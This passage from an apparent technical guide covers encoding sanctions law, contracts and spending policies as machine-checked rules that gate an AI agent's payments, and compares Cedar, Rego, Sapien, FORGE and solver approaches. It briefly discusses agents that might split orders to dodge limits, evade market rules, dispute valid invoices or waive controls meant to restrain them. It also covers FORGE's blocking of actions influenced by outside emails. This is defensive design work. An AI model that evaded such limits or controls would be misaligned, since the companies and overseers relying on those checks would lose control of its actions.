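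Firms find the control test difficult too. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) summarizes 42 responses to the government's consultation. Respondents said that assessments based on limited information were costly, and that problems arose most often with state-linked entities, politically connected people and trusts. The distributor could encode those features, and any recent transfer of shares by a sanctioned person, as warning signs. Any warning sign would refer the payment to the compliance officer for review, but a supplier with none could still fail the test.

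To combine several countries' laws, a developer can give each rule a jurisdiction and refuse a payment if any applicable rule forbids it. In the example, the gate refuses a dollar payment through New York even if UK law permits it. However, deciding whether a country's law applies can require judgment. OFSI, for instance, decides case by case whether a transaction has a connection to the UK. A gate that always follows the strictest rule could also break EU law by refusing a payment, because the EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

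### The version in force on the day

A company may need to know what the law was on a past date, for instance when an auditor asks about an old payment. A program can store each version of a rule with its start and end dates, and use the version that was in force on that date.

US export controls are a good test of encoding legal duties. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company at least 50% owned by firms on a US restricted list faces the same restrictions as those firms. The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, then suspended it from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026 (BIS, 2025). The rule was to return on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues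 one year suspension of new Affiliates Rule*.

If the distributor resold controlled American parts to such a company, the rule would restrict a shipment on October 15, 2025 but not one on November 15, 2025. If a developer deleted the rule during the suspension, later checks of the October shipment would give the wrong answer, and the developer might forget to restore the rule a year later.

The system should also record when the company loaded each version. The Affiliates Rule applied from September 29, but the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on September 30. A gate that took its rules from the journal would have used the old law for a day. By comparing the load date with the effective date, an auditor can see whether a gate misapplied the rules it had or hadn't yet received the new one.

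Legal definitions change as well as rules. *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) define certain areas of Ukraine outside government control. On July 20, 2022, the definition covered parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. By March 2024, it also covered parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. This changed the scope of every rule that uses the definition, even if the rule's own wording stayed the same.

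Even when a system stores dated versions of a law, a developer still has to work out which date determines the version that applies. If the distributor orders goods in March, receives the invoice in April and pays in May, a change in the law between those dates may or may not apply to the payment. Sometimes the amending law includes a transitional provision that specifies which version applies, and the developer has to find and encode it.

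Court rulings can also change the law without changing its text. Regulation 7's two ownership conditions have the same wording in HM Treasury's 2026 document as in 2019, but English courts have interpreted the control test several times since. In June 2024, for example, a judge sorted control into four categories, including control that a person might acquire in the future, but a database of statutes would have shown no change that day.

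Finally, the official text may be out of date. The UK's legislation website warns that its revised versions "may not be fully up to date". Amendments are often written as instructions to edit the existing text, for example by inserting a new paragraph after paragraph (3). Software can apply the edit, but someone still has to work out which encoded rules it affects.

### Forty years of writing law as code

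Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to encode legislation in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They encoded a large part of the 1981 act in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. Under one provision, a person born in the UK after the act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a citizen or settled in the country. This provision converts almost directly into a rule with those conditions, and the program can show which rules led to its answer.

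Other provisions were harder to encode. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Negation as failure could express this, but the program then had to be able to withdraw its conclusion if the parents were later found. The program also couldn't decide whether phrases in the act such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" applied, so a person had to supply the answer.

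Catala is a more recent language for statutes that describe calculations, such as tax and benefits laws. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and write the code for each passage next to its text, so that a later reader can compare the two.

The language has built-in support for exceptions to rules. A program checks a rule's exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's result. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that rule's own condition is true. If two or more apply and nothing ranks them, it reports a conflict instead of choosing. One of the researchers' examples is the US tax on selling a home. An owner can generally exclude up to $250,000 of the gain, and a couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if they meet certain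 conditions. On a gain of $300,000, $50,000 is taxable under the general rule and nothing is taxable under the exception for couples. When the researchers encoded French family benefits, they found an error in the government's own implementation.

Both projects depended on someone first deciding what the text meant. To test how much those decisions vary, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley had several legally trained people independently encode the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks (*Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, 2021). The coders' rules became much more alike when they agreed on the key legal terms beforehand, but they still differed over what the provisions meant and how finely to divide them.

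The researchers therefore distinguish between checking that code is technically valid and checking that it matches the meaning a court would give the statute. *Encoding Legislation* (2023), a later article, adds that some difficulties can't be resolved in advance because they depend on the facts of a future case. Agreement between coders doesn't prove that the code is correct, since people who settle on the same definitions can share the same mistake. A sensible precaution for the distributor would be to have two people encode R6 separately and send every difference to a sanctions lawyer.

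Language models can now do some of this work. In *From Text to Structure* (2023), Janatian, Westermann and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn legislation into structured decision paths for a legal help system. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of these paths as good as or better than those people had made. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme combined language models with a program that calculates tax from formal rules, and found that translating the statutes into logic beforehand greatly improved the results. These tests used models that are now out of date, so current ones would probably do better. But Witt and colleagues found that competent people reading the same provision may disagree about the right answer, and a better model would not remove that difficulty.

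### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software largely worked as its designers intended, but their design did not comply with the law.

Australian law generally based a person's benefit on their income in each two-week period, but the tax office often held only annual figures. The scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every two-week period. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system could calculate a debt, and the person had to produce old payslips or bank records to disprove it.

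Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights they were out of work. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which people who need temporary benefits often don't have.

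In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about averaging as early as 2014.

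Testing the software against its specification would not have caught the error, because the specification included averaging. Someone had to compare the formula with the statute. The scheme also put the burden of its missing data on the people it accused. The distributor would do something similar if it lacked a supplier's ownership records, assumed the worst and made the supplier prove otherwise. Refusing to pay may be justified when sanctions may apply, but the gate should report the reason as "ownership unknown", not "sanctioned".

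### Agents designed to obey the law

Encoding every relevant law in advance is impractical, so some legal scholars want the agent itself to follow the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal instructions from the people they work for.

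O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the law governing human agents, such as employees and brokers. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts, that law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for breaking it. An employer who wants a clerk to pay a sanctioned firm has to find one willing to take that risk. That risk would not deter an obedient AI agent, so an employer using one would face one fewer obstacle to breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would restore that obstacle by placing legal duties directly on AI agents. They also point out that earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into code, whereas current models can read statutes and reason about open-textured words.

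*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) sets out several difficulties with this kind of approach. Legislators wrote existing laws for people, and an action harmless when one person does it may cause harm when millions of fast agents do. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets.

Many laws also depend on intent, and it isn't clear what would count as an agent's intent. R2 raises the same problem by forbidding splitting purchases "to avoid a limit". An agent might split an order because smaller orders had gone through faster before, without mentioning the limit in its reasoning. The UK's strict liability for sanctions breaches avoids this difficulty, since enforcement doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

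HM Treasury suspects that strict liability already leads firms to turn away lawful customers when they can't tell whether a sanctioned person is in control. Where the law is uncertain, an agent trained to avoid any possible illegality might do the same, and much faster. An agent trained to tolerate some legal risk would need a limit on that risk, and the distributor would probably not want a model to set it.

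A law-following model offers no firmer guarantee than any other model, but it could still help with laws that nobody at the distributor thought to encode. If a supplier offered a bribe in exchange for early payment, no clause from R1 to R7 would stop the agent from accepting, but a model that recognized bribery could refuse. The gate would still enforce rules such as R6, where the company can state the test and an error would have serious consequences.

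### Financial firms and their existing duties

In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for companies that develop or use AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls will manage those risks as they arise.

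The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks. One of these is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. "Foreseeable harm" is as open-textured as "reasonable steps", so a bank would have the same difficulty encoding the duty as the distributor has with R7. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), firms welcomed the decision not to write special rules but found it hard to work out how the existing ones apply to new uses of AI. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026 in response to such concerns.

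The distributor isn't a financial firm, so the guidance would affect it mainly through a UK bank. Albu reports that the authority wants firms to consider how they will recognize a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. The bank might therefore ask the distributor for proof of the agent's authority, including the €5,000 limit in R1.

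Some existing payment rules fit agents badly. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The consumer has approved the budget but no particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorized and who bears the loss. UK rules also require many payers to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint, which an agent lacks. The law firm expects regulators to treat the customer's initial authorization separately from a check that each payment falls within it. That check is close to a gate's comparison of a payment with an approval limit.

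## Encoding contracts and internal governance documents

A company can renegotiate a contract or amend its own policy, but it can't rewrite a statute. A developer encoding contracts and policies spends much of the effort finding out who may change or waive each term. Contracts also consist largely of obligations, which a gate that checks proposed actions can't enforce alone.

### Obligations with deadlines

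Besides the gate, R5 needs a timer that counts the days, a monitor that compares each deadline with the payment records, and a defined response to a missed deadline.

Legalese's *How obligations unfold* shows why an encoded contract needs a timer, which is easy to overlook. In L4, a language for writing contracts as code, a rule takes a start time and a list of events and returns one of three results: fulfilled, in breach, or still owed with some time remaining. Suppose a seller must deliver within 14 days. Delivery on day 10 fulfills the duty. If the next event of any kind comes on day 20, the seller is in breach. But if no event arrives, the duty stays open because the program has received no event dated after the deadline. A daily clock event would solve this for R5.

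*Deontics and Time in Contracts* (Watt et al.) defines fulfillment in L4 as the responsible party performing the required action within the deadline. If the distributor's parent company pays an invoice instead, L4 skips the event because the wrong party acted, and the monitor later reports a breach even though the supplier has its money. But people can discharge each other's obligations, for example by returning someone else's library book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes. R5 should therefore test whether the supplier has received the money, whoever sent it.

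The €12,000 invoice could then pass through four states. In this example, it arrived on March 1, and interest on late payments is 10% a year under the contract.

| State | When it begins | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The company receives the invoice on March 1 | Counts the days and warns staff on March 21 |
| Fulfilled | The supplier receives payment by March 31 | Closes the record |
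| Breached | March 31 ends without payment | Starts calculating interest and alerts the accounts-payable manager |
| Remedied | The supplier receives the €12,000 and whatever else the company owes for paying late | Closes the record but keeps the breach in the history |

If the company pays on April 10, it owes €12,000 × 10% × 10/365 = €32.88 in interest. The EU's 2011 directive on late payment also entitles the supplier to at least €40 for recovery costs, which brings the total to about €73. A dispute would pause this sequence, since R5 covers only undisputed invoices. The contract should specify whether the 30 days resume or start again when the dispute ends.

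A gate can catch obligations that arise only when the agent takes some other action. In the in-car system built by Bouchekir and colleagues, any window open more than 20% must close when the air conditioning comes on. If the agent proposes to switch on the air conditioning while the driver's window is at 25% and the passenger's at 100%, the system estimates the state of the car after that action and returns the two missing window-closing calls for the agent to add. The distributor could use the same method to require a notice to the supplier's old address with every change of bank details. The method wouldn't help with R5, because the 30 days start when an invoice arrives, whatever the agent does.

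### Duties that begin with a breach

The duty to pay interest applies only because the company has broken its duty to pay on time. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it causes a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation and permission. Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. Applied to R5, it starts from four statements, where O means "it ought to be that", p means "the company pays on time" and i means "the company pays interest":

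1. O(p): the company ought to pay on time.
2. O(p → ¬i): it ought to be that, if the company pays on time, it pays no interest.
3. ¬p → O(i): if the company does not pay on time, it ought to pay interest.
4. ¬p: the company does not pay on time.

All four statements seem true of any ordinary late invoice. But statements 1 and 2 together imply that the company ought not to pay interest, and statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicts, so the set is inconsistent. Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because a single conflict still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows. After the first late invoice, a monitor using such a logic could no longer distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

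One proposed solution separates the duties in time. The duty to pay on time applies until March 31, and the duty to pay interest applies afterward. This works for R5, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attempts to solve the paradox with time not very plausible. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbors, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. The duty not to tell them applies before he has failed to turn up, so time does not separate it from the duty to go.

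Contract languages mostly avoid the problem by treating each obligation as a record with a state. Symboleo is one such language, which Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues present in *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*. An obligation names who owes the duty, to whom, under what condition and what must happen. In simplified form, R5 would be:

```
Opay:  O(distributor, supplier, true, paid by day 30)
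Olate: violates(Opay) -> O(distributor, supplier, true,
                           paid with interest)
```

If day 30 passes without payment, the payment obligation, Opay, moves into a violated state, which creates the obligation to pay interest, Olate. The program never has to derive that the company both should and should not pay interest. This approach suits penalties that follow a breach, but it would not suit a rule such as "don't email bank details, but if you do, encrypt the email", because the encryption has to happen before or during the breach.

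Parvizimosaed and colleagues encode a sale of meat in which a late buyer owes an extra percentage and the seller may suspend deliveries. Symboleo represents the seller's choice as a power, a right to change someone's obligations. For the distributor, one late payment could therefore interrupt supplies as well as cost interest, so the monitor must record any suspension notice. Developers should not copy the example's late-payment duty, which has no deadline, so a buyer who never pays never breaches it. L4 allows a chain of fallbacks, each with its own deadline.

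Contract languages also differ on whether remedying a breach completes a contract. In Symboleo, a contract can end successfully after a breach if all the duties the breach created have been met. The model in *A SHACL-based Data Consistency Solution for Contract Compliance Verification* (2025) marks a contract as fulfilled when all its obligations are fulfilled. A company using that model would need to decide whether paying an invoice late, with interest, counts as fulfilling the obligation.

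### Day 30 without a delivery receipt

Suppose it is March 31, the invoice is still unpaid and the warehouse has no delivery receipt. R5 requires payment today, but R4 forbids it. The gate refuses the payment, and the monitor records a breach at midnight. Both programs have worked correctly, but the company still has to decide what to do.

The ranking used for legal duties would put the supplier contract above company policy, so a gate that applied it here would release €12,000 for goods that may never have arrived. The ranking correctly implies that R4 is no defense if the supplier claims interest. That doesn't mean the company should pay, because it can choose to pay ten days late and bear the cost of about €73, but it can't choose to make a payment that R6 forbids.

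| Resolution | When it fits | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the missing receipt | The goods arrived but nobody recorded them | Warehouse staff who checked the goods |
| Dispute the invoice | The goods have not arrived or are wrong | Accounts-payable manager |
| Agree on a later date | Staff need a few days to trace the delivery | The supplier, at the request of the head of purchasing |
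| Waive R4 for this payment | Other evidence, such as the carrier's signed note, shows delivery | Head of purchasing, who owns R4 |
| Pay late, with interest | Nothing else is ready in time | Finance director, advised by legal counsel |

The agent should not choose among these options, because it might dispute a valid invoice just to suspend the payment deadline, or waive a control meant to restrain the agent itself. It can still look for the carrier's note, draft an email to the supplier and send the options to the right person. Since most of the options take time, the monitor should warn staff about a missing receipt by day 20.

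The collision may also come from a careless reading of the contract. Some contracts start the payment period when the invoice or the goods arrive, whichever is later. In Symboleo, delivery would then be a condition of the obligation to pay, which would not take effect until the goods arrived.

### Terms that depend on the supplier or on judgment

Suppose the distributor may transfer a supply contract to a sister company only with the supplier's consent, "not to be unreasonably withheld". The developer can encode consent as not requested, pending, given or refused, and have the gate allow the transfer only when it is given. If ten days' silence counts as consent under the contract, the developer must add another timer to the monitor.

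A refusal is harder to handle because the contract may still permit the transfer if the refusal was unreasonable, and a program can't determine whether it was. The gate should send the case to legal counsel, since the distributor bears the loss if it goes ahead with the transfer and a court later finds the refusal reasonable.

A promise to use "best efforts" concerns how hard someone tries. If the distributor has promised best efforts to settle invoice disputes within ten days, it can keep the promise and still fail to settle one. No single event shows that it has fulfilled the obligation. The monitor can check that staff phoned the supplier within two days and involved a manager by day eight, but a person has to judge whether that was enough. Such terms are open-textured, like "reasonable steps" in R7, but here the parties could agree that two calls and a meeting count as best efforts, and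 a program can check whether those took place.

### Several documents, one contract

A supply contract may consist of a framework agreement, standard terms and an order form. An order-of-precedence clause ranks these documents in case they conflict. For example, if the framework allows 30 days for payment, the order form allows 45, and the clause ranks the order form first, a payment on day 40 is on time under the contract but still breaks R5 as the distributor wrote it. The monitor should therefore track the two deadlines separately. If the order form doesn't mention payment, there is no conflict and the framework's 30 days apply.

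The ranking has to be stored with each contract, because another supplier may rank the same documents differently. It may also vary by subject, for instance if the framework prevails on liability and the order form on price.

A side letter is a separate agreement that changes or adds to the main contract. For example, a supplier might write in June that the distributor may take 60 days to pay over the summer. Whether this change is binding can depend on the main contract. In *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause that required changes to be agreed in writing and signed by both sides before they took effect. Legal counsel should therefore confirm that each side letter is binding before anyone encodes it. Until then, the monitor can keep the original deadline, which at worst makes the distributor pay earlier than necessary.

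### Resolutions, delegations and unwritten practice

A board resolution is a formal decision by a company's directors. It normally overrides policies that managers issue, but it may appear only in meeting minutes. If the board votes in June to stop buying equipment until September, the gate will keep allowing €4,000 equipment orders under R1 until someone encodes the decision. Whoever keeps the minutes should send every resolution that affects spending, with its start and end dates, to the owners of the relevant rules.

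A delegation of authority passes a power from one person to another. Since nobody can pass on more authority than they have, the limit at the end of a chain is the lowest limit along it. Suppose a budget manager with a €50,000 limit goes on leave and gives a deputy authority for up to €20,000 from July 1 to July 14. The deputy can approve a €12,000 invoice on July 10 but not one for €30,000, and can approve neither on July 15. The delegation record should also state whether the deputy may delegate further and what happens if the manager leaves the company. An approval matrix, which lists who may approve what, can then use these records.

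Staff practice sometimes contradicts the written policy. Suppose the distributor's clerks have paid one trusted freight firm for years without waiting for a delivery receipt. If the developer encodes R4 as written, the agent will refuse payments that staff routinely make. Encoding the practice instead would give the agent a permission that nobody with authority approved. The head of purchasing should either amend R4 or end the practice.

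A developer can find such practices by running the draft constraints on last year's payments. If most of the refused payments went to one supplier, they probably reflect a habit rather than a series of mistakes.

### Why an internal limit may not bind outsiders

A supplier may never have heard of R1. If a configuration error let the agent order €60,000 of racking from an American supplier without any human approval, the distributor could not escape the order merely by showing that nobody there knew about it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms (reproduced in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). The rationale is that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

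Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law and doesn't address internal spending limits. Another part of the act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with an electronic agent that gave them no chance to correct them. It doesn't cover errors by the company's own agent, so the company would have to rely on the contract or the general law of mistake for those.

Courts often apply the doctrine of apparent authority to human employees. It binds a company when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an employee had authority, even if the employee exceeded a private limit. Agency law scholar Deborah DeMott argues that AI agents are tools, not agents in the legal sense, but that apparent authority could still help establish liability. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, replies that a company may already be liable for its tools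 without that doctrine. Mik also questions how well the doctrine fits, since a customer may not think of a company and its software as separate parties. On either view, the distributor would struggle to use R1 as a defense against the supplier.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer booking after a death in the family that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case has limited value as a precedent for R1 because the tribunal handles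 small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the dispute concerned misleading information rather than an agent that exceeded a spending limit.

A more recent dispute in North Carolina is closer to R1. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a landlord's AI assistant emailed Laura Mack, a tenant who owed $4,000 in rent, and agreed to let her pay on November 30. The email was signed with the apartment complex's name and did not disclose that an AI had written it. Days later, Mack received an eviction notice, and the leasing office allegedly told her that the AI had granted the extension by mistake. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) reported in December that Mack was still fighting the eviction. If the court reaches the question, its ruling may indicate whether a company can rely on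 a limit it never disclosed.

Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) found no UK guidance, as of May 2026, on who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. The law firm suggests that regulators might deal with fraud by borrowing from the rule for consumers tricked into sending money. Under that rule, the sending and receiving payment firms usually reimburse the victim and split the cost equally, up to £85,000. The distributor could not count on similar protection.

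The gate should therefore check orders and outgoing promises as well as payments. Once the agent has placed a binding order, the distributor owes the money even if the gate blocks the payment, and blocking it may also breach R5. The distributor can also state in its purchasing terms that orders above €5,000 need a named manager's signature. A supplier that has read those terms would find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on the agent alone.

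### Keeping the code and the documents in step

A small amendment to a contract can change many lines of the code generated from it. In *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts*, Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) added time limits to a simple contract for selling electricity. Each version took about 41 lines of Symboleo, from which a program generated about 618 lines of JavaScript. Adding one or two phrases changed 2.1% to 8.1% of the JavaScript, across several files. Phrases that tied one event to another, such as payment "within 2 weeks" of delivery, caused the largest changes.

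These figures are line counts from one short contract and don't measure mistakes, but they support generating the gate's code from a short specification instead of editing it by hand. They also suggest which amendments to R5 would take the most work. Shortening the period from 30 days to 14 changes one number, while starting it at delivery requires a new event and a reliable source for that event.

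The rule register already lists an owner for each rule. It should also record the versions of the source document and the code, who approved the change and when it takes effect. If the register stores a fingerprint of each source sentence (a short value computed from its text), a program can flag every rule whose sentence has changed.

Most owners can't review code, so they should sign off on worked examples. For R1, the finance director could confirm that €5,000.00 needs no human approval and that €5,000.01 needs a budget manager's approval. Someone other than the developer should then release the new version, and the agent should have no access to the rule files.

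A new version of a contract must not silently change existing obligations. Suppose an invoice arrives on March 20 under a 30-day term, and an amendment on April 1 shortens the term to 14 days. If the monitor applies the new term to this invoice, the due date moves from April 19 to April 3. The amendment should specify whether it covers earlier invoices, and the monitor should store the applicable version with each open obligation.

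Exceptions need an owner, a reason, a scope and an end date. The head of purchasing might waive R4 for one freight firm until June 30 while the warehouse replaces its scanners. From July 1, the gate stops applying the waiver, even if nobody has deleted it. The agent may ask for a renewal, but only the head of purchasing can grant one. If the same waiver keeps coming up for renewal, R4 probably needs amending.

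## Choosing a rule language and proving things about the rules

Once the owners have agreed on what each rule in the register means, a developer must write the rules in a language the gate can evaluate. Languages differ mainly in what information a rule can use. Some rules need only the current call and the company's records, while others depend on the agent's earlier calls or on which messages and documents may have influenced the agent. More expressive languages are usually harder to analyze, so the choice of language also limits what a developer can prove about the rules before the agent makes any payments.

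### Rules about the current call

Cedar is the open-source language behind AWS's gate. A Cedar policy permits or forbids something. It can name a principal (who acts), an action and a resource (what they act on), and it may add conditions. This one covers the lowest band of R1, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"payables",
        action == Action::"pay",
        resource is Invoice)
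when { resource.total <= 500000 };
```

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most operations in the Cedar language take constant time. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. But without loops it can't add up a list of unknown length, such as a supplier's recent orders under R2. Another program has to calculate the total and supply it as a fact.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. The same condition looks like this:

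```
allow if {
    input.action == "pay"
    input.total <= 500000
}
```

Rego can add up a list, so it could do R2's arithmetic, but it doesn't let a rule refer to itself. The US ownership rule for sanctions defines blocked companies in terms of other blocked companies, so a developer can't directly write a Rego version that handles ownership chains of every length.

Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, found that it was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three example applications. The difference could matter to a website that checks thousands of requests a second, but it would hardly matter to a distributor that pays a few hundred invoices a day.

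### Rules about earlier calls

Suppose the agent must look up an invoice before paying it, and must pay exactly the total it finds. Cedar and Rego don't keep a history of calls, so the developer would have to store one separately. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a language for such rules. A Sapien policy is a regular expression, like the patterns programmers use to search text, but it describes a permitted sequence of tool calls:

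```
get_invoice(id="4471")@inv .
pay(invoice="4471", amount=PREDICATE(same_total))

def same_total(amount):
    return amount == inv.result["total"]
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@inv` saves the result of the lookup. Sapien turns the pattern into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. The first state allows only the lookup, so Sapien denies a payment. Once the lookup returns a total of €12,000, the automaton moves to a second state, which allows a payment of €12,000 but not one of €21,000. After the payment no moves remain, so the agent can't pay the invoice twice in the same task.

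Other operators allow repetition, a choice between calls, or two subtasks whose steps may alternate. If both subtasks begin with a search, the first search could belong to either one. Sapien tracks both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

These checks take less than a millisecond. A rule can also call a language model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document. These calls added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to the average task in one set of short tests.

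A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task. This is a problem for R3 because if someone changed a supplier's address during last week's task, this week's policy has no record of the change unless it requires a lookup of the supplier's history.

### Rules about where information came from

FORGE, the research gate that records what may have influenced an action, uses Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. A FORGE policy for R7 might contain these rules:

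```
Outside(e) :- SupplierEmail(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Outside(f).
Deny(a)    :- ChangeBank(a), Outside(a), not PhoneConfirmed(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule labels a supplier's email as outside information, and the second passes the label to anything that depends on the email. The third blocks a change of bank details that carries the label, unless someone has confirmed the request by phone.

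FORGE gets the `DependsOn` facts from a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Suppose one agent summarizes a supplier's email, and a second agent reads only the summary before trying to change the supplier's bank details. The email's label passes to the summary and then to the call, so FORGE blocks the call.

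Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of 0.19 ms per check at the gate with 32 agents running at once. FORGE's graph is deliberately cautious and assumes that every message in a model's history may have influenced its next output. A rule can therefore block a call because the agent had read an email, but it can't limit the block to cases where the email changed the agent's decision. Unnecessary arrows in the graph can cause false refusals, but if an arrow is missing, the rules can't account for a real influence.

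### Solvers and fixed vocabularies

A developer can also write rules as constraints for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. R1's first limit becomes:

```
(assert (=> (> total 500000) managerApproved))
```

The arrow means "implies", so the constraint requires a manager's approval for any total above €5,000. Solvers suit rules that relate many numbers, but they are slower than the other approaches. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports solving times of up to 40 ms for queries about Cedar policies, which use a carefully restricted set of formulas. Statements about every possible record can make a solver time out or return "unknown", leaving the gate without a verdict. Standard first-order formulas also can't describe an ownership chain of unlimited length, so a developer would have to set a maximum length.

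At the other extreme, a rule can combine true-or-false conditions from a small fixed list. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content), which forbids publishing sensitive information. Evaluating the formula takes almost no time, but QuadSentinel uses a language model to decide which conditions are true, so a check can be slow or wrong. Such rules also can't compare two people or two amounts. R3 would need a ready-made condition such as "the approver changed this supplier's record", and another program would have to work out whether it was true.

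Most of the distributor's clauses depend on company records, so Cedar or Rego could handle R1, R3, R4 and R6 if other programs supply the totals, change histories and search results. FORGE would be more useful for R7, where it matters which email led to a request. R5 still needs its timer and monitor, whichever language the gate uses.

### R4 in Cedar and in Datalog

R4 forbids paying an invoice without a matching purchase order (R4a) and delivery receipt (R4b). For invoices that list one kind of item, the Cedar version could be:

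```
// R4a
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource has order &&
         resource.order.quantity == resource.quantity &&
         resource.order.price == resource.price };

// R4b
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource has receipt &&
         resource.receipt.quantity == resource.quantity };
```

In Datalog, with i for the invoice, q for the quantity and p for the price, it could be:

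```
OrderMatches(i)   :- Invoice(i, q, p), Order(i, q, p).
ReceiptMatches(i) :- Invoice(i, q, _), Receipt(i, q).
Deny(a) :- Pay(a, i), not OrderMatches(i).
Deny(a) :- Pay(a, i), not ReceiptMatches(i).
```

Suppose the €12,000 invoice is for 40 barcode scanners at €300 each. The purchase order has the same quantity and price, but the warehouse received only 38.

Cedar gets the same result whether it evaluates R4a or R4b first. The order exists and both comparisons are true, so R4a's "unless" condition holds and R4a doesn't forbid the payment. For R4b, the receipt exists, but 38 does not equal 40. Its "unless" condition is false, so R4b forbids the payment and the verdict is Deny.

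Datalog starts from the facts and derives whatever follows from them. A repeated letter must have the same value each time. The invoice and the order meet this condition, so Datalog derives `OrderMatches`. It doesn't derive `ReceiptMatches` from the invoice and the receipt, because q can't be both 40 and 38. The last rule then derives `Deny`.

Both systems also report the reason for their verdict. Cedar returns the identifier of the policy that determined it, and FORGE returns a trace of the denial, so the agent can ask the warehouse about the two missing scanners.

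If the other two scanners arrive on Wednesday with their own receipt, both versions will still wrongly refuse the payment, because no single receipt is for 40. Fixing this in Cedar requires another program to add up the receipts. Plain Datalog can't add them up either, but many Datalog engines include a sum function.

### When rules disagree or none applies

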